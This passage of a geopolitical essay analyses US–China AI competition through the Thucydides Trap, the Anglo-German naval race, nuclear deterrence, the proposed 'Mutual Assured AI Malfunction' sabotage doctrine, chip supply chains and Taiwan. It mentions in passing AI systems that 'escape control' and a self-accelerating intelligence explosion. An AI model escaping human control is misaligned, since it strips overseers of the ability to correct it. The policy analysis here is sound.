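The argument for the fourth premise starts from mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker. If the attacker doubles its own arsenal and destroys 95%, 50 remain, and the result is much the same. Beyond some point, extra weapons add very little, so both sides can safely stop building more.

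Allison and Schmidt write that they "have not been able to identify any analogous plateau" in AI. If a better system always gives its owner a further advantage, neither country reaches a level where it can safely slow down. They offer this as one of five questions that leave them uneasy, and do not claim to have proved that no plateau exists.

Allison and Schmidt conclude that the United States "can and must win" the race, chiefly by recruiting the best people from all over the world, but that it and China should also explore safer alternatives to unlimited competition. They see no contradiction between the two, and cite Apple and Samsung, which compete fiercely in smartphones while Samsung supplies Apple with parts.

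The two conclusions are compatible if winning means having better companies and somewhat better weapons. A country could win in that sense and still agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, or to share warnings about systems that escape control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while competing in other areas. The conclusions conflict if winning means a lead so large that the loser could not defend itself, because China would then have no reason to accept limits that kept it in second place. Rival states also cannot usefully sue each other over a broken agreement, as Apple and Samsung can.

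If China is about to overtake the United States, as the essay forecasts, Washington should want limits now and Beijing should prefer to wait for better terms, which makes an agreement harder still. AI also lacks the plateau that nuclear weapons reached once both sides could retaliate, and the main treaties limiting American and Soviet arsenals came after that point.

Allison's book offers four strategies for discussion, which are accommodating China, undermining it, negotiating a long peace and redefining the relationship. Many readers nonetheless take the book as advice to accommodate China, and that advice is also in tension with "must win." Allison could consistently favor conceding some regional questions while competing hard in technology. But Britain avoided war with the United States partly by letting it take the lead in the Americas, and a country that must win in AI has ruled out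 a similar concession in the field it considers decisive.

### From arms control to sabotage

Allison developed the case for limits with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which Foreign Affairs published in October 2023. They called the United States and China the only two AI superpowers and proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discuss the dangers in person. A group of scientists from both countries would advise the two leaders, and an international agency like the one for atomic energy might come later. Kissinger and Allison knew that nuclear arms control was an imperfect precedent. Private companies lead in AI, the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and inspectors can count missiles far more easily than copies of a program. Biden and Xi agreed that November to hold government talks on AI, but not to set any limits.

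In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training of a model, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centers. Since each government knows this, none should make the attempt. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang argued that the leading AI powers were already in this situation, and recommended making it more stable, for instance by building data centers far from cities.

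Unlike MAD, which threatens a state that has attacked, their proposal threatens one that has attacked nobody but may soon become too strong to resist. This is the reasoning behind preventive war. The proposal also requires more from intelligence agencies. A nuclear power can wait for the missiles to arrive before deciding to retaliate, but a saboteur has to recognize a bid for dominance in time, and both sides need roughly the same idea of what counts as one.

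The paper also changes what Schmidt meant by winning. He and his co-authors still wanted the United States to compete in chips and military AI, but they opposed a crash program to reach superintelligence first because they expected China to try to stop it. This makes his two earlier conclusions easier to reconcile, since the goal is now a strong position rather than a monopoly.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two countries, that only money and physical supply can slow. He thinks a détente would also relieve the pressure on the companies to behave badly. He sees rough parallels in the nuclear weapons and illegal drug races of the late 1950s and early 1960s.

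### The naval race as a warning about cost

Schmidt invokes the Anglo-German naval race in an essay on AI written with Ferguson and the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen, which Foreign Affairs published on 20 October 2026. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they argue that the United States and China have built a new kind of empire, whose territory includes knowledge. Other countries depend on the empires' models and chips and cannot easily do without them. In the comparison, the United States is still the established power and China the challenger.

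The three worry most about exhaustion. They write that empires more often wear themselves out defending what they hold than fall to a rival. One of their examples is HMS Dreadnought, which made Britain's own older fleet obsolete. In the Chinese translation on the site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they add that the race nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914 and clashed with the Liberal government's new pensions for the elderly. The outcome between Washington and Beijing may therefore depend mainly on who can pay for the race.

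The example supports their point about cost but not about the result. They write that the ship wiped out an advantage Britain had built up over a century, but Britain was still clearly ahead of Germany in modern battleships in 1914, largely because it could raise new taxes more easily. This is good evidence that public finance can decide an arms race, but poor evidence that the race ruined the leader, since the debts that forced Britain to give up its empire came from two world wars.

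From this they conclude that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three. According to Huxiu's summary, American interest payments in 2024, at about $881 billion, exceeded defense spending of about $874 billion. The economist Andrew Watt objects that this confuses money with real resources. He argues that a government that borrows in a currency it issues cannot be crushed by such debts in the same way, though it still has to choose between military and civilian uses of its resources. Even if he is right, AI is still limited by the scarcity of power stations, chip factories and skilled engineers, whatever the interest rate.

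The essay does not rule out war. According to Huxiu's summary, the three regard Taiwan's chip factories as a danger and suggest that the United States and China limit models with extreme abilities in cyberattack or biological design, but admit that compliance would be hard to monitor.

### The forecast six years later

In 2020 Allison and Schmidt wrote that, in their "best judgment", the United States would on the current trajectory keep a narrow lead for five years (to August 2025), after which China would catch up and quickly pass it.

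They were right that the lead was narrow. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. China had still not overtaken the United States by October 2026, when Schmidt and his co-authors, according to Huxiu, credited the United States with the most advanced models and chips, and China with more plentiful electricity and stronger manufacturing.

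Allison and Schmidt attached a condition to their forecast, and the condition has held up better. They expected China to benefit from its data if the next decade brought mainly new applications of existing methods, and the United States to benefit from its talent if it brought breakthroughs. The large language models that followed were closer to a breakthrough, but they needed enormous computing power. Schmidt had earlier ranked talent above computing power, but by 2026 he had reversed that ranking. He, Ferguson and Klaassen argue that a country below some minimum of energy, capital and computing power cannot take part in the race.

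A defender of the 2020 essay can say that its warning worked. The forecast assumed that the United States would carry on as before, but from October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The forecast also covered the whole decade, which has a few years left. And the gap between the two countries' best models does not fully test a forecast about which would lead in "applying AI", because a country whose models are seven months behind may still be ahead in using AI in its factories, hospitals or army.

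## Objections to applying the analogy to AI competition

### Battleships and a general-purpose technology

Governments owned the dreadnoughts and could use them only for war, whereas private companies build most AI, largely for civilian customers. In 1914 a naval yearbook was enough to show that Britain had far more dreadnoughts than Germany, but nobody has a reliable way to count AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, contrast AI with planes and missiles, and call existing assessments of its abilities imprecise and often inaccurate.

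AI capabilities are harder to measure than battleship fleets. Some writers think this makes war more likely, because two rivals can each conclude that they would win. The naval race gives this view some support, since British alarm peaked in 1909, when the public stopped trusting the count of German ships. So this difference weakens the analogy without making AI any safer.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the more basic objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Most accounts of technology and power look instead for the country that first dominates a new industry. Spreading a technology takes decades because firms have to redesign factories and train workers, so a large supply of ordinary engineers matters more than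 a few brilliant inventors.

Ding's main test is the second industrial revolution, in the decades before 1914. Germany dominated the period's most advanced new industry, chemicals, and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. If leading such industries determined economic power, Germany should have become the foremost economy, but the United States did. Ding credits machine tools, which American firms used to make interchangeable parts for products such as sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and manufacturers agreed on common standards, so methods passed easily from one trade to another. Britain had pioneered many of these tools but used them less widely. Electricity came too late to explain America's rise, since it did little for productivity until the 1920s. Ding makes a similar argument about Japan in the 1980s, which excelled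 at consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, where computers spread further.

On this account, the more important of Britain's two challengers was the United States, which overtook Britain without a war between them. The account also removes much of the motive for preventive war, because that motive depends on power shifting quickly. If AI spreads as slowly as machine tools did, the ruling power will have no deadline by which it must act. Ding told The Wire China that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in AI, and that the United States is better than China at spreading technologies.

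Ding draws on three industrial revolutions, an even smaller sample than Allison's sixteen rivalries, and tries to explain economic leadership, not war. Germany came second in the contest for economic leadership and was still strong enough to fight two world wars.

Defenders of the race analogy reply that AI may not spread slowly. Rendall and colleagues describe an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. They see early signs of this in the work AI coding agents already do for AI engineers. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. In that case, being first would matter far more than having a broad base of engineers.

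The disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will change national power. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, which would hardly matter if AI changed national power as slowly as electricity did. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of progress at the old rate. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance of a more than tenfold speed-up within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But AI researchers are not experts on manufacturing or the military, and procuring and producing new weapons would still take time.

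Theft could also shorten any lead in AI, whereas Germany could copy the idea of a dreadnought but still had to build the ship. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of Google's trade secrets by a Chinese national.

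### Nuclear weapons

Britain and Germany could expect to survive a war in 1914. Nuclear weapons increase the losses from fighting, which the earlier preventive-war example calls c. Suppose c is 5 instead of 0.1, while p₁ remains 0.7 and p₂ remains 0.3. For the ruling power, war now is worth 1.4 − 5, or −3.6. Peace is worth 1, because the ruling power would give up the prize in the second period rather than fight for it. Once c exceeds 1, the value of the whole prize in one period, no shift in power can make preventive war better than peace.

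The sixteen Thucydides Trap cases offer limited support for the view that nuclear deterrence makes war between great powers less likely. Twelve of the fourteen rivalries before 1945 ended in war, and neither of the two since then has. If the four peaceful outcomes were distributed at random among the sixteen cases, there would be a 5% chance that both later ones were peaceful. But one of the two is Germany's rise within a Europe of close allies, where nuclear deterrence had little to do with the result. The other is the Cold War, which came close to disaster over Cuba in 1962.

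Victor Gao, vice president of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, argues in 凤凰网's *高志凯：满足这两个前提，中美终将迎来“不可避免的和平”* (November 2026) that applying the lesson of Allison's wars to two nuclear powers is a fallacy, because all of those wars were conventional. The war between the United States and Japan is an exception, since it ended with two atomic bombs, though only the United States had them. Gao predicts an "inevitable peace", provided that China has an invincible army and Washington knows it. That peace would depend on deterrence, which can fail.

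Allison gives nuclear weapons more weight than Gao suggests. In his book, he argues that all-out war between nuclear superpowers is no longer a justifiable choice, but that their leaders must still be prepared to risk one. The Chinese news outlet Caixin Global reported that at Davos in January 2026 he said mutual deterrence was stabilizing relations between China and the United States. He also said the international security order was at greater risk than at any earlier time in his audience's lives. According to Gao, Allison still maintained there that the Thucydidean logic was accurate. The two positions are compatible if the danger comes from a crisis that gets out of hand rather than a planned attack.

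AI could reopen the question by making retaliation less certain. In the example, an attack is worthwhile only if the expected loss from retaliation is below 0.4. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 5, the attacker would have to think its probability was below 8%. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Both sides are predicting what sensors and defenses might do, without an example of AI neutralizing a nuclear force. China's growing arsenal also makes a disarming strike harder. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes the arsenal as part of a more volatile three-way rivalry with Russia and the United States.

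Brundage worries more about what governments will believe. A state that thinks its rival is about to neutralize its deterrent may feel it must strike first, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, but the usual term is preventive war, since no attack is imminent. He notes that governments took years to develop the ideas and channels that stabilized the Cold War, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

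A state that fears losing its deterrent would still face the other side's missiles if it struck first, so it would still lose 5. With the numbers above, striking would make sense only if the state expected to lose more than 4.6 by waiting, nearly as much as in a nuclear war. Some leaders might see defeat that way. Rendall and colleagues quote Schmidt and his co-authors on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and recall that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Cuba. Still, they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computer research, unless an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree in the Perry World House collection about whether advanced AI would alter the nuclear balance at all.

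### Chips and Taiwan

The United States and China also depend on some of the same factories. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but Brundage notes that they rely on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. A war over Taiwan would probably stop production there and would threaten more than $500 billion a year in US–China trade. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites that trade, along with deterrence, as a powerful reason to avoid war.

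Trade did not prevent war in 1914, when Britain was Germany's largest export market and Lloyd's of London insured German merchant ships. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than most traded goods, so losing them would hurt more. But the fear of losing them can restrain only a country that can buy them. If export controls keep the best chips out of China, the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories would harm the United States more than China. Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China on certain conditions therefore strengthens Chinese AI but also gives Beijing more to lose from a war.

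Both governments are trying to reduce their dependence. Gao expects China to make all the chips it needs within a few years. PBS's *Trump and Xi hold meeting as China state visit begins* reports that Donald Trump has sought to bring more chipmaking to the United States, and that the country imported more goods from Taiwan than from China in early 2026. Brundage warns that separate supply chains could weaken the incentive to negotiate limits on AI and make compliance harder to check.

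Those who see Taiwan as a trigger can cite the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which in May 2026 called the island "the biggest point of risk" between the two countries. The resemblance to 1914 is only partial, because Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia drew in its German ally, while China claims Taiwan for itself. Japan in 1941 may be a closer parallel. The United States cut off its oil, and Japanese leaders chose to attack before their reserves ran out. Chip controls could likewise persuade Beijing that its position will only get worse. But Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of the American frontier despite the controls, while Japan's navy could not have sailed without oil.

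The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the competition in AI, and the timing of any war over the island depends on more than AI. James Lee, in IGCC's *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum* (November 2026), recalls an American admiral's warning that China might be able to attempt an invasion around 2027. Lee also reports that more than half of the senior officials purged at the party's October meeting came from the upper ranks of the military, which led analysts to think a war less likely in the near term. Taiwan's chip industry makes the island more valuable to control, but it would also make a war more damaging. For now the damage probably matters more, because an invader could hardly expect to capture the factories in working order, and neither country can replace them quickly.

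### Looser alliances

The political scientist Ming Wan argues in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* that alliances explain great-power wars better than shifts in power do. He divides Allison's sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. If alliances made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. States also look for allies when they already expect a war, so the danger of war may have led to some of the alliances.

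Wan finds today's rivals less entangled in alliances than those of 1914. Trump has weakened American alliances, and China has only one mutual defense treaty, with North Korea. China stayed out when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a Chinese strategic partner. The United States and China are also large enough to protect themselves without allies, as the superpowers were in the Cold War.

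Lee draws nearly the opposite lesson from Thucydides. In his reading, Sparta let Athens acquire everything it needed to deny others access to the Aegean, and the Athenians then felt confident enough to refuse Sparta's ultimatum. He wants Washington to keep investing in alliances so that Beijing does not expect force to succeed.

Looser ties make it less likely that an ally will drag a great power into war, but more likely that a rival will misjudge whether it will fight. The crisis of 1914 supports both points. Germany's close alliance with Austria-Hungary pulled it into the quarrel with Serbia, while Britain's loose understanding with France left German leaders hoping, as late as 29 July, that Britain would stay neutral. A clearer British promise might have deterred them, though it might also have encouraged France and Russia to take more risks.

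AI also complicates Wan's suggestion that new military technology makes the United States less dependent on allies. The country depends heavily on them in chips, because its export controls work only if the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate.

### Whether talk of a race feeds the race

In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review of a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding argued that exaggerating China's strengths in AI encouraged zero-sum thinking, which could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. They reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018. Lee expected China to match or overtake the United States in AI, but the reviewers doubted, for example, that Chinese data was a general resource like oil, since a dataset is mostly useful for questions about that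 data. They also quoted Schmidt's 2017 forecast, made three years before his essay with Allison, that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025, though China was not ahead by 2025.

Later critics go further. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use the arms-race story to resist regulation at home, and that the story reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

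These critics have shown that the story is useful to AI companies, but that does not make it false. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the charge that the race began as "a fiction", but it also cites a trillion-yuan investment plan from the Bank of China and a report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Gao predicts that China will win the competition in AI. None of this proves that China is racing to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues say only that the story may yet push China to do so. To show that the story is self-fulfilling, the critics would need evidence that Chinese policy changed in response to it rather than to American actions such as the chip controls.

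The same charge applies to the Thucydides Trap. Gao says Allison's book has persuaded much of official Washington that war is coming, and that this belief easily leads to the conclusion that fighting sooner is better than fighting later. He gives no evidence about what American officials believe, but the inference he fears is the logic of preventive war.

Xi Jinping has adopted the phrase. In Beijing in May 2026, he asked Trump whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026). At the White House in September, he said that the trap "can be overcome", which Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, calls perhaps the most consequential sentence of the visit. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen with Trump and Vladimir Putin,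 Xi said that the trap was by no means destiny and that the outcome depended on the choices of the major powers.

This was a change of position, since Xi had said in 2015 that there was no such thing as the trap. Smith and Zhang (2026) point this out in *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. They argue that Beijing now uses the idea to present American fear as the problem and to excuse its own conduct. They quote an opinion piece in the state-run Global Times that says trouble starts when the established power fears its challenger. Their best counterexample is India, which is also growing fast but alarms far fewer countries. The Lowy Institute commentary likewise calls Xi's usage a "pre-emptive defence", which assigns blame before anything has gone wrong.

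The criticism fits the Global Times better than it fits Allison, who includes the rising power's sense of entitlement in his account of the stress. In November, Xi also placed responsibility on all the major powers. But a theory that traces war to a ruling power's fear is always convenient for that power's rival, just as Crowe's account of German blackmail was convenient for Britain.

Allison replies that he offers the trap as a warning. Smith and Zhang themselves quote his stated aim of alerting a Washington he feared was "sleepwalking towards a war with China". Such warnings have helped before. When the Cuban missile crisis began, John F. Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of war in 1914, and his brother Robert recalled that he was determined not to repeat the mistakes it described. The Athenians who accepted Corcyra's alliance, by contrast, had heard that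 war was coming whatever they did. Allison says that war can be avoided, though the title *Destined for War* suggests otherwise.

So far the shared phrase has led to more agreement on nuclear weapons than on AI. In *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China's Shenzhen*, Zhao and Sun (2026) reported for the Global Times that the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Wang found no breakthrough on AI at the White House summit two months earlier.
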